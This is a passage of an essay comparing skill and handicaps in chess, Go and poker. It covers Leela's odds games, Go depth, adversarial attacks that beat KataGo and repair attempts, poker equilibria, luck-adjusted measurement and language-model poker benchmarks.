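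Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes the best test at a larger handicap, in which 19 strong players played Leela at a chess club in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move and could earn prize money for a win or a draw. Because they played in one room, cheating was much less of a worry than online. Leela played at blitz speed, taking only seconds over a move, on home computers that handled many games at once.

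| Opponents and handicap | Games | Leela won | Drawn | Leela lost | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem, rook odds | 31 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |
| Jerusalem, rook odds, titled players only | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2417 |
| Jerusalem, two-knight odds | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1743 |
| Jerusalem, knight odds | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | not given |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50, blitz, rook odds | 59 | 39 | 11 | 9 | 2909 |

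A performance rating is the rating at which the Elo formula predicts the score a player achieved. Leela scored 22 points out of 31 at rook odds, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. The formula places Leela about $400\log_{10}(22/9) \approx 155$ points above them, for a performance rating of 2321. With only 31 games, the result is consistent with any rating from about 2220 to 2460, assuming the games were independent.

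The estimate may be inaccurate for other reasons. Twelve of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings, so the field was probably stronger than its ratings. There may also be an error in the other direction, because the two players who beat Leela in the first round moved to knight odds for the second and had no chance to beat it again at rook odds. The two-knight rating is the least certain because it comes from five games. Three of those were against children of 12 or 13, and one of the five was scored as a draw after Leela's computer crashed.

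Every player who beat Leela at rook odds in Jerusalem did so with at least 97% accuracy, which Lichess calculates by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's. Some players lost with 90–92% accuracy. The losses mostly came from complicated tactics that a master would usually see with enough time, but Leela produced so many that the players eventually missed one.

The blitz results in the last row come from games played since February 2025, mostly with three minutes a player and two seconds added per move. Leela's performance was nearly 600 points higher in these games than in Jerusalem. The side with extra material has to check many threats and can't do so properly in a few seconds.

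Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, also lost a match at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5, even though he had White in eight of the 14 games. Kaufman recalls in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had already lost 14–2 at knight odds and drawn a match at queen odds in bullet chess, which is faster than blitz.

In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the opponent without a knight. The players had three minutes a game at first, and later three minutes plus a second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that grandmasters and International Masters, the rank just below grandmaster, played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize, by 20 to 14, after a losing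 first day. Players took more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela, and they often failed to win endgames while still a piece ahead.

The next challenge opened in March and gave opponents an advantage of two knights. In test games shortly before, the International Master Kacper Drozdowski had beaten Leela convincingly at those odds, which he hadn't managed at odds of a queen for a knight.

Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that blitz proves nothing because people make silly oversights at that speed. Kaufman agreed that errors are larger and more frequent in blitz, and said a bot's rating should fall by several hundred points in long games. The Jerusalem result supports both men. The blitz figures don't apply to slow chess, but Leela still beat masters at rook odds when they had hours to think.

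### Why online results can mislead

Most of the evidence about ordinary players comes from games on Lichess, where the odds bots had played more than a million games by 6 December 2025. Players choose their own handicap and decide when to stop. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that players who start winning regularly stop or move to a harder handicap, while those who keep losing stay interested, which raises the share of losses at each level. Players may also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than they would against a person. A commenter adds that people resign early because the games don't affect their rating and they can always play Leela again. The post's author guesses that these effects inflate Leela's apparent strength by a couple of hundred points.

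Other biases favour the humans. According to a Lichess blog post, a patient player can find a winning opening against the knight-odds bot by trial and error. Another player wrote that he had played about 70 games at queen odds until his score passed 50%. Someone who stops at that point will report a better score than his usual results justify. Some players may also cheat by consulting an engine, which Kaufman considers harder to detect in long games. Online data is therefore good evidence that Leela can overcome a large handicap, but poor evidence of exactly what handicap would make a match even.

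### Stronger players gain more from extra pieces

The value of a handicap depends on how strong the player receiving it is. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimated the rating gap that a knight makes up for at different levels, based mostly on games against his students.

| Player giving a knight | Even opponent | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
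| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

He thinks a knight is worth around 1,000 points when the weaker player is about International Master level, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. An extra piece is worth less to weaker players because they are more likely to lose it by accident. titotal's father could therefore beat him at queen odds when titotal was a child, though Stockfish couldn't when titotal was an adult.

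This makes it hard to set a simple exchange rate between skill and resources. A side needs some skill to benefit from its resources, and those resources become more valuable as its play improves. Advice could therefore help the weaker player a great deal. If titotal could ask Stockfish for moves while keeping his extra queen, even Leela would almost certainly lose, because he would no longer make the mistakes it depends on.

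The value of a piece also changes during the game. After Jerusalem, Leela Chess Zero estimated that a missing rook is worth only about four missing pawns at the start of the game, compared with three for a knight and eight for a queen. The usual figure of five for a rook applies to endgames. This fits titotal's game, in which his extra rook did little until most of the other pieces had gone.

### A limit of the game and a limit of one program

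titotal's general claim survives in chess. Some handicaps are too large for any player, and at the extreme the rules guarantee it: a lone king can't give checkmate, so no amount of intelligence can win with one. Smaller handicaps can also be enough. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess in his life took on Leela without its bishops and knights. He played nine games, one of which was a stalemate, before finally winning.

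His estimate of where that point lies no longer holds. Losing nine games in ten at queen odds was a limitation of Stockfish, which was not designed for the task. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the first queen-odds bot at about 1800 on Lichess's rapid scale, where titotal was rated 1600. The Elo formula would give him an average score of about 24% against it. By December 2024 the developers put the bot between 2000 and 2700, depending on the speed of the game. If they were using the same scale, his expected score would be at most about 9%. He might do better in slow games by trading pieces, as he did against Stockfish, but he would be unlikely to win 90% of them.

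A player who starts without a queen would almost certainly lose to perfect play. Against a person, the player's best possible score depends on how often that person would make mistakes when facing the most difficult play possible. Nobody knows what that score is, but Stockfish's and Leela's scores are both lower bounds on it, and Leela's is much higher.

Leela could still get better at odds chess. It learned from a model of how people play in general, and a future version could study an individual opponent's past games to predict that person's mistakes. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* predicts moderate gains from such changes, while the Leela Chess Zero project expects the odds bots to keep improving much faster than engines do in normal chess.

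## Go: a deeper game without draws

Some readers of titotal's chess experiment objected that chess is too limited to show what a much stronger player can do, and suggested Go as a better model of the world. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19×19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White receives a bonus for moving second, such as 6.5 points, and the half point prevents a tie. Most rule sets also forbid a move that recreates an earlier position, so players can't draw by repetition as they can in chess.

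Small errors therefore matter more in Go. A chess player who falls slightly behind can usually draw, but in a close game of Go a single lost point can decide the result. Go games are also long, often more than 200 moves, which gives a slightly better player many chances to gain. Suppose that player gains a tenth of a point on average in each exchange of moves, with a standard deviation of one point. After 25 exchanges, the average lead is 2.5 points with a standard deviation of 5, and the better player is ahead about 69% of the time. After 100 exchanges, the average lead and the standard deviation are both 10 points, and the figure rises to about 84%, because the average lead grows in proportion to the number of exchanges while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

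The lack of draws doesn't remove the skill ceiling. With a half-point bonus, the same colour wins every game between perfect players, so if they swap colours they win one game each. As in chess, nobody can average more than 50% against a perfect opponent. Programs may already be close to that limit on small boards. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a huge collection of 9×9 openings analysed with the Go program KataGo, under a scoring rule that allows ties. Most lines classed as draws in the previous edition are still classed as draws in the new one, although some other evaluations changed a lot.

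### Counting levels of skill

The *depth* of a game is the number of skill levels it has, where players at each level reliably beat those at the level below. Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015), in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, take "reliably" to mean at least 60% of the time. The depth is then the length of the longest chain of players in which each one beats the next that often. One step in the chain corresponds to $400\log_{10}(0.6/0.4) \approx 70$ Elo points. They give these lower bounds:

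| Game | Depth |
|---|---|
| Go, 19×19 board | 40 |
| Chess | 16 |
| Go, 9×9 board | 14 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 11 |
| Checkers | 8 |
| Backgammon | 4 |
| Poker | 1 |

Tic-tac-toe, which isn't on their list, can have only a few levels, because even a child can learn to force a draw against any opponent.

The table probably exaggerates Go's lead over chess, because its figures don't all seem to use the same step size. The gap between titotal's rating of about 1100 and Carlsen's peak of 2882 contains 25 steps of 70 points, already more than the 16 levels listed for chess. The estimate for full-size Go draws partly on a count by a Go player, S. Ravera, who found 13 classes of players, each beating the class below 75% of the time. Cauwet and colleagues converted these into about 35 levels at 60%. At Ravera's 75% standard, about nine steps separate titotal from Carlsen. Go still looks deeper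 than chess, but by less than a factor of two and a half.

Depth also depends on which players count. Two Go players could use their opening moves to signal numbers to each other, and the one with the higher number could then resign. A chain of such players would be astronomically long and involve no skill. Cauwet and colleagues conclude that the measure makes no sense without some restriction on the players. *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (2023) criticizes older measures of depth for ignoring luck, which might make them wrong by a wide margin in some games. Ignoring luck matters less for Go, which has no dice or hidden cards.

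*Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (2021) describes the "strategy ladder" that Frank Lantz and his co-authors use to think about a game's depth. Its rungs are the strategies that players can learn. In tic-tac-toe these are roughly completing a line, blocking the opponent's line and making two threats at once, after which there is nothing left to learn. Go players can study for a lifetime and keep finding new rungs.

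### The spinning top

Ranking players on a ladder works only if, when Ann beats Bob and Bob beats Carol, Ann also beats Carol. This fails in rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the games people enjoy contain both a ladder and many such cycles. They picture a spinning top whose height represents skill and whose width represents the number of cycles at that level. The top is widest among mediocre strategies and narrows towards the best ones, so style should matter less as players improve.

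"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" estimates how wide the middle can be by calculating how much information players can exchange through their moves while either side can still win or lose. If each player can send $n$ bits, one can construct about $2^n$ strategies that beat one another in any pattern, including one long cycle. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Almost all of these are useless, like the players who signal numbers through their moves and then resign, so the comparison shows how many options Go has rather than how much skill it rewards.

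The evidence that the top narrows comes from experiments on nine games, with around 1,000 computer players in most of them. Czarnecki and colleagues found the expected shape in games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. But their Go experiment used a 3×3 board, so it doesn't show whether the best strategies on a full board are free of cycles.

### How far programs have passed professionals

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in four games out of five. DeepMind rated that version at 3,739. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, reached about 4,500 after three days of training, which implies an expected score of nearly 99% against the earlier version.

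KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated its rating through a chain of comparisons with other programs. Without search, KataGo's network played like a weak professional, with a rating of about 2,738. Searching 512 positions per move raised this to about 4,500, roughly 650 points above the top human, which predicts a score of about 98% against that player. The chain starts from another program's 20–0 record against four top professionals. Wang and colleagues inferred from this record a win rate of at least 90% against the best human, but 20 wins alone support a lower bound of only about 83%. Using 83% would reduce the estimate by about 120 points.

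A KataGo training run that ended in June 2020 finished more than 700 Elo points above the run from a year earlier. In 2026 KataGo's developers switched to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. According to KataGo's training site that September, a problem in training was probably still holding the new networks back. The developers estimate that doubling the program's speed adds 150–250 Elo points, compared with about 73 points per doubling in the chess data from Thompson and colleagues. This suggests that Go programs still have a lot of room to improve.

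These gains are hard to translate into an advantage over people because KataGo's networks get their ratings from games against one another. A poster in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* quoted a rating of about 13,227 for one earlier network, a number that can't be compared with human ratings.

Handicap games give a more direct comparison. The weaker player starts with extra stones, so players can adjust the handicap more finely than in chess. The program has to be suited to handicap games, as Stockfish's poor play without its queen showed. Programs trained like AlphaZero play badly when far behind. KataGo plays strongly in those positions, and Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* credits this to its playing for a better score as well as for a win.

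In 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo reportedly beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, and the result depends on how much computing power KataGo had. Still, KataGo's advantage seems to be worth only a few stones, even though it would win nearly every game played without a handicap.

Long before AlphaGo, professionals guessed at the handicap they would need against a perfect player, usually around three or four stones. Nobody can test these guesses, but Shin's result doesn't make them implausible. Wang and colleagues judge that a professional with nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. If so, even perfect play in Go can't overcome a large enough handicap. The handicap that makes a game even must shrink as the weaker player approaches perfection, because two perfect players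 need none.

### Weak players that beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues then beat KataGo with a program that didn't play Go well. They trained this program, which they call an adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, much as Leela's odds search models human mistakes. The researchers could run that network on any position but didn't use its internal weights.

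Their first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early. At that point KataGo's network typically predicted a win by about 134 points, though it was one move from losing by 86. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost every game.

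They repeated the training against the patched program and found a more serious flaw. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the whole ring. KataGo's network usually gave itself more than a 99% chance of winning until just before the capture. The attack also worked without the patch:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
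|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so more search isn't a practical defence.

The Elo formula would place an opponent that scores 97.3% against KataGo more than 600 points above it, and therefore over 1,200 points above the best human. But human amateurs beat this adversary, and KataGo beats amateurs, so the three form a cycle that includes one of the strongest Go players in existence. This cycle contradicts the simplest version of the spinning top, in which every strategy at a higher level beats every strategy at a lower one. Czarnecki and colleagues also give a looser version that compares whole groups of strategies, and a single cycle doesn't refute it.

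People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving it nine stones, a handicap that should let a professional beat anyone.

### Attempts to repair the flaw

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped working and won none of 50 games against a new network that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network when the network searched 4,096 positions per move.

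In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses. They attacked later KataGo networks, which had trained on many more of these positions. They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender trained against it. Finally, they built a new Go program with a transformer, because KataGo's developer had suggested that the older type of network judged groups of stones too locally.

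| Repair | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, to December 2023 | Offering two stones to capture | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
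| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the attack with two stones, KataGo gives the stones away and then can't recapture, because doing so would repeat an earlier position. The other attacks in the table are variations on the ring. A person would find them about equally easy to stop, but training KataGo against one shape didn't reliably protect it against the next.

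The repairs did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the newly trained attacker almost always lost once KataGo searched 4,096 positions. But training this attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, so Tseng and colleagues think faster ways to generate attacks could eventually produce a safe program.

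The transformer result suggests that the older type of network didn't cause the flaw. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program learns only from opponents that share its habits. If neither copy tries to capture a ring, neither learns to defend one. Their result gives reason to doubt that KataGo's switch to transformers in 2026 removed the flaw, although the new networks are much stronger than the one Tseng and colleagues built. KataGo's networks also struggle in other unfamiliar settings. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, the official networks begin to play nonsensically on boards more than 30 points wide, where a specially trained network nearly always beats them.

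### Average strength and worst-case safety

A rating averages results over the opponents a player meets. *Exploitability* measures how much more a perfect opponent could win against a given strategy than against perfect play. Suppose a program always loses from one type of position, but ordinary opponents reach it only once in 10,000 games. The flaw would have no noticeable effect on the program's rating, but an opponent who knows about it and can steer every game towards it will win every time.

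Any successful attack on a player sets a minimum for that player's exploitability. A perfect player averages at least half a point per game over both colours against any opponent. KataGo averaged 0.027 against the ring attack when it searched 4,096 positions. If the colours were balanced, its exploitability was therefore at least 0.473 points per game, out of a maximum of 0.5. By this measure KataGo was almost as far from perfect play as a player can be, although its average strength was far above any human's.

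The attackers could practise against a copy of KataGo that never changed, an advantage that a weaker side often lacks. Training the ring adversary took about a million games. Once it existed, though, Pelrine needed only its game records to learn the attack, and people have since used it against several other Go programs. An opponent that learned from its first defeat would be harder to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a Go program while attackers are still probing it, so that they have no fixed target.

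## Poker: when luck hides skill

A clearly stronger Go player wins nearly every game, but a clearly stronger poker player can lose money for weeks, because the cards affect any one session far more than the difference in skill does. Two-player poker also limits what skill can achieve in a way unrelated to luck, because there is a balanced way of playing that no opponent can beat on average. Playing more hands reduces the effect of the cards but doesn't help anyone beat balanced play.

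In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player holds two private cards and shares up to five more that the dealer reveals in stages. At each stage, players can fold and give up the hand, call an opponent's bet by matching it, or raise. The last player left, or the one with the best cards at the end, wins the pot. Two players must make small bets before the betting starts. The larger of these, the *big blind*, is the usual unit for measuring results. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts the win rate of strong professionals at around 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

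### How many hands skill needs

Suppose a player wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands on average, with a standard deviation of 100. To see how her chance of being ahead changes over time, let $X$ and $Y$ be the amounts by which two blocks of 100 hands differ from their averages. The squared deviation of the total is

$$(X+Y)^2 = X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY.$$

If the blocks are independent, good luck in one indicates nothing about luck in the other, so $XY$ averages zero and the variances simply add. After $n$ blocks, the variance is $n \times 100^2$ and the standard deviation is $100\sqrt{n}$, while the average lead is $5n$. Her average lead, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

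$$z = \frac{5n}{100\sqrt{n}} = 0.05\sqrt{n}.$$

Totals over many hands roughly follow a bell curve, which turns $z$ into a probability.

| Hands | Average lead | Standard deviation | Chance that the better player is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 316 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 69% |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 84% |
| 160,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 98% |

Quadrupling the number of hands only doubles $z$, so a player with half the edge needs 640,000 hands instead of 160,000 to reach 98%. Even at a rapid 200 hands an hour, 160,000 hands take 800 hours.

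This makes matches between people and programs expensive to run. In 2015 four professionals played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico, which lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals consider that a huge margin, but in *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) judged the result to be of borderline statistical significance. In their own simulated games, the standard deviation was about 130 big blinds per 100 hands. With that standard deviation, the average over 800 blocks of 100 hands has a standard error of $130/\sqrt{800} \approx 4.6$, so Claudico's loss was only about two standard errors from zero.

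Some studies still use much smaller samples. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) tested several language models over 100 hands each against Slumbot, a program that won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018. Qwen3-4B, a small model, won an average of 1.5 big blinds per hand, while the much larger GPT-5 lost 0.7. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the gap of 2.3 has a standard error of about 1.8, so it is too small to rank the two models. Qwen3-4B also failed to give a readable action in 79 of 258 decisions, and the test substituted a check (staying in without betting) or a call each time.

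Tournaments can hide skill for even longer, because a few players take most of the prize money. Imagine that 100 people pay $100 each and the winner takes everything. A player who is twice as likely to win as the average entrant has a 2% chance, so she doubles her money on average. After 50 tournaments, she still has a 36% chance of never having won ($0.98^{50}$). Real tournaments pay more than one place, which reduces the effect.

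### Play that no opponent can beat on average

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. When two players compete and one's gain is the other's loss, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players take turns in each seat. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, with each option equally likely.

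A single bet in poker works in a similar way. Suppose the pot holds $100 and Ann can bet another $100. Half the time she has the best hand, and she always bets it. The rest of the time she has nothing, so she can either bluff or give the pot to Bob. When she bets, Bob must decide whether to call without seeing her cards. The table gives Ann's average result per hand.

| How often Ann bluffs with nothing | Bob calls half her bets | Bob always calls | Bob always folds |
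|---|---|---|---|
| Always | $75 | $50 | $100 |
| Half the time | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| Never | $75 | $100 | $50 |

For instance, if Ann always bluffs and Bob always calls, she wins $200 with each good hand and loses $100 with each bad one, for an average of $50. If Ann bluffs half the time, she averages $75 whatever Bob does. If Bob calls half the time, he holds her to $75 however often she bluffs. A superintelligence in either seat couldn't do better against a balanced opponent unless it found a way to learn about the hidden cards.

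Finding such a balance for a whole game takes enormous computation. Bowling, Burch and colleagues almost managed it in 2015 for two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of bets and the number of raises. They give an extended account in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017). The game has about $3 \times 10^{14}$ decision points.

Their program, Cepheus, used a method called counterfactual regret minimization. The program plays against itself and, for each action available at a decision, adds up how much more it would have won by taking that action. This total is called the action's regret. The program then chooses each action in proportion to its regret. If the regret is 30 for raising and 10 for calling, it will raise 75% of the time and call 25%. Over many rounds, this moves both sides' play towards equilibrium. Bowling and colleagues ran 1,579 rounds on 200 computers,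 which took 68.5 days.

A perfect opponent could win only 0.099 big blinds per 100 hands from the resulting strategy. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a human lifetime is too short to detect such a small flaw. They imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The standard deviation in limit hold'em is about 50 big blinds per 100 hands, so the average over that lifetime has a standard error of 0.064 big blinds per 100 hands. Even a perfect opponent would have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing the lifetime behind. Bowling and colleagues also proved that the dealer has an advantage of about 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which is why the 0.099 limit requires players to swap seats.

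No-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips, is far too large to handle this way. The two-player version has about $10^{161}$ decision points. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm describe how their program Libratus approximates balanced play. It first solves a simplified game that groups similar hands and bets together. Later in each hand, it calculates a more detailed strategy for the current situation, one that fits the rest of its play.

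In January 2017, four professionals who specialized in the two-player game played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days, competing for shares of $200,000. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives Libratus's final lead as $1,766,250 in chips, which is 14.7 big blinds of $100 per 100 hands. If Libratus had no advantage and the hands were independent, the probability of it doing this well would have been about 0.0002. The margin was therefore large enough to show its skill without any adjustment for luck.

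### Safe play and play that punishes mistakes

Balanced play can win less than another strategy would against an opponent who makes mistakes. If Ann always bluffs, Bob saves $25 a hand by always calling instead of calling half the time, as balanced play requires. But if Ann notices and stops bluffing, her average rises to $100, which is $25 more than she would make against balanced play, so the exploitability of always calling is $25 a hand. Bob has to choose between a strategy that is safe against anyone and one that wins more from a particular opponent but could lose to another.

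Brown and Sandholm designed Libratus to be hard to exploit rather than to exploit its opponents, because trying to exploit an opponent makes a player exploitable too, except with some conservative techniques. Libratus used the professionals' bets to fix weaknesses in its own strategy. Each night, it selected bet sizes that they had used often and that its simplified version of the game handled poorly, then calculated proper responses to them.

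As with KataGo, ordinary results were a poor guide to how exploitable older limit poker programs were. Bowling and colleagues tested these programs against Cepheus and calculated how much a perfect opponent could win from each.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus, big blinds per 100 hands | Loss to a perfect opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 2.7 | 29.8 |
| Polaris 2008 | 2.2 | 23.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 1.9 | 44.1 |
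| Hyperborean 2011 | 0.8 | 10.6 |
| Cepheus | 0 | 0.1 |

Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than the earlier programs did, although it was far more exploitable. Polaris narrowly beat professionals in its 2008 match, yet a perfect opponent could have taken more than ten times as much from it as Cepheus did. So a much more intelligent player could gain a lot by exploiting an imperfect opponent. But it would have to learn the opponent's weaknesses, whereas the figures in the last column assume complete knowledge of the opponent's strategy. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm wrote that, outside small games, existing methods of exploitation needed too many hands to compete with human ability.

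Safe play still wins plenty from people, because they make mistakes that lose money against any sound strategy. After their 2015 announcement, Bowling and colleagues let the public play Cepheus online. They warn that the top scorers in such a group are more likely to be the luckiest than the strongest. To separate skill from luck, they ranked the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands on half of their hands and measured their results on the other half. In that other half, Cepheus won 22.5 big blinds per 100 hands from the lowest-ranked fifth and 8.7 from the highest. If luck alone had produced the ranking, the groups should have done about equally well, so the gap, found in a sample of almost 1.8 million hands, shows a difference in skill.

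### Taking luck out of the measurement

Researchers can also reduce the number of hands they need by estimating how much of a result was luck. AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues developed, does this by correcting the chip count. Suppose a program and its opponent have each put 100 big blinds into the pot, and the program has an 80% chance of winning with one card to come. Its average result from that point is

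$$0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 100 = 60.$$

AIVAT adds 160 if the program loses 100 and subtracts 40 if it wins 100, so the hand counts as a win of 60 either way. The corrections average zero ($0.8 \times (-40) + 0.2 \times 160 = 0$), so they remove the luck of the last card without favouring either player.

AIVAT also corrects for the program's own random choices, such as whether to bluff, which is possible because the program's developers know the probabilities. It averages over all the cards the program could have held after the same bets, instead of using only the cards it did hold. This works because the opponent couldn't see the program's cards, and so would have acted the same way against any of them. In tests on no-limit hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from 26.0 to 8.1 chips per hand. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it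 fell by a factor of about ten.

Brown and Sandholm (2019) used this method to test Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em. In one experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days, each day against five professionals from a group of 13. Its adjusted win rate was 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5 and a *p*-value of 0.028. In another, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies won an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5 and a *p*-value of 0.014. Together, the results are fairly good evidence that Pluribus was the stronger player, though neither is overwhelming on its own.

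Public accounts made the result sound simpler. Facebook AI, which employed Brown, wrote that at a dollar a chip Pluribus would have won about $5 a hand, and Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* reported that it "raked in" about $480 per 100 hands. Both figures correspond to the luck-adjusted rate. Kim and Sandholm (2026) point out in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that Pluribus finished behind in chips against the five professionals. The claim that Pluribus was better therefore depends on the luck adjustment. The chip loss doesn't refute that claim, because a player with a true edge of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 100 has nearly a one-in-three chance of being behind after 10,000 hands.

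That adjustment can badly mislead if researchers choose it after seeing the results. AIVAT needs an estimate of how valuable each position is. A poor estimate removes less luck but leaves the average unbiased, as long as researchers choose it in advance. Kim and Sandholm deliberately fitted the estimate to the Pluribus data instead. They made every player appear to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other estimates, they could make the same player appear to be a certain winner or a certain loser. They say the original Pluribus results were correct and that they meant their experiment only as a warning.

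AIVAT has also made it practical to test language models. Provost and colleagues, who work for the poker-training company GTO Wizard, had each of 14 models play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against the company's own program. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 big blinds per 100 hands, plus or minus 3. GPT-4, released less than three years earlier, lost 136, about twice as much as a player who folds whenever possible. As of March 2026, the best general-purpose models still played far worse than specialized poker programs.

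The models are probably weaker than these scores suggest. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its own hands, and it re-raised before the shared cards only with its strongest holdings, so an observant opponent would know when to fold. GTO Wizard's program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it can't exploit such patterns. It is like Bob when he always calls half of Ann's bets, which lets her bluff too much or too little without winning less. The benchmark penalizes actions that lose money against balanced play, but not reasonable actions that a model chooses too often or too rarely.

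### Why the guarantee fails with more players

With three or more players, playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose. Brown and Sandholm explain this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing of the players is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player independently works out an equilibrium and takes a place in it, they probably won't end up evenly spaced.

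Opponents can also collude. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each choose heads or tails. If one of them differs from the other two, that player wins a dollar from each, and if all three match, nobody pays. Choosing at random is an equilibrium strategy, and if everyone does it, each player breaks even on average. But if Ann and Bob secretly agree that one will always choose heads and the other tails, Carol must match one of them, and the odd one out is always Ann or Bob. However intelligent she is, Carol loses a dollar every round for as long as she keeps playing and their agreement holds.

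Pluribus is evidence that self-play can produce excellent results without the two-player guarantee, but Brown and Sandholm didn't test it against a coalition. In the experiment with five professionals, each player competed for a share of $50,000 under an alias and didn't know who the others were. The five copies of Pluribus in the other experiment couldn't collude either, because the program doesn't recognize its opponents or adapt to them. Poker's rules forbid partnerships, but players of the board game Diplomacy win by negotiating alliances. The two-player guarantee is therefore a poor guide to conflicts in which the weaker sides can cooperate.

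### One decisive contest or many small ones

Repetition favours the more skilled side, so the weaker side should prefer a single decisive contest. If the better side wins each contest 60% of the time and the contests are independent, the weaker side has a 40% chance of winning one contest but only about a 2% chance of winning a best-of-101 series. If a hundred attacks all depend on the same faulty map, they are not independent, and repetition may not reduce the role of luck.

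A skilled poker player can also fold bad hands for little or nothing, wait for better ones, and look for weaker opponents. If weaker opponents raise her win rate from 5 big blinds per 100 hands to 20, she needs only a sixteenth as many hands to be equally sure of finishing ahead, or 10,000 instead of 160,000. How much this kind of choice helps in a conflict depends on whether the other side lets her wait.

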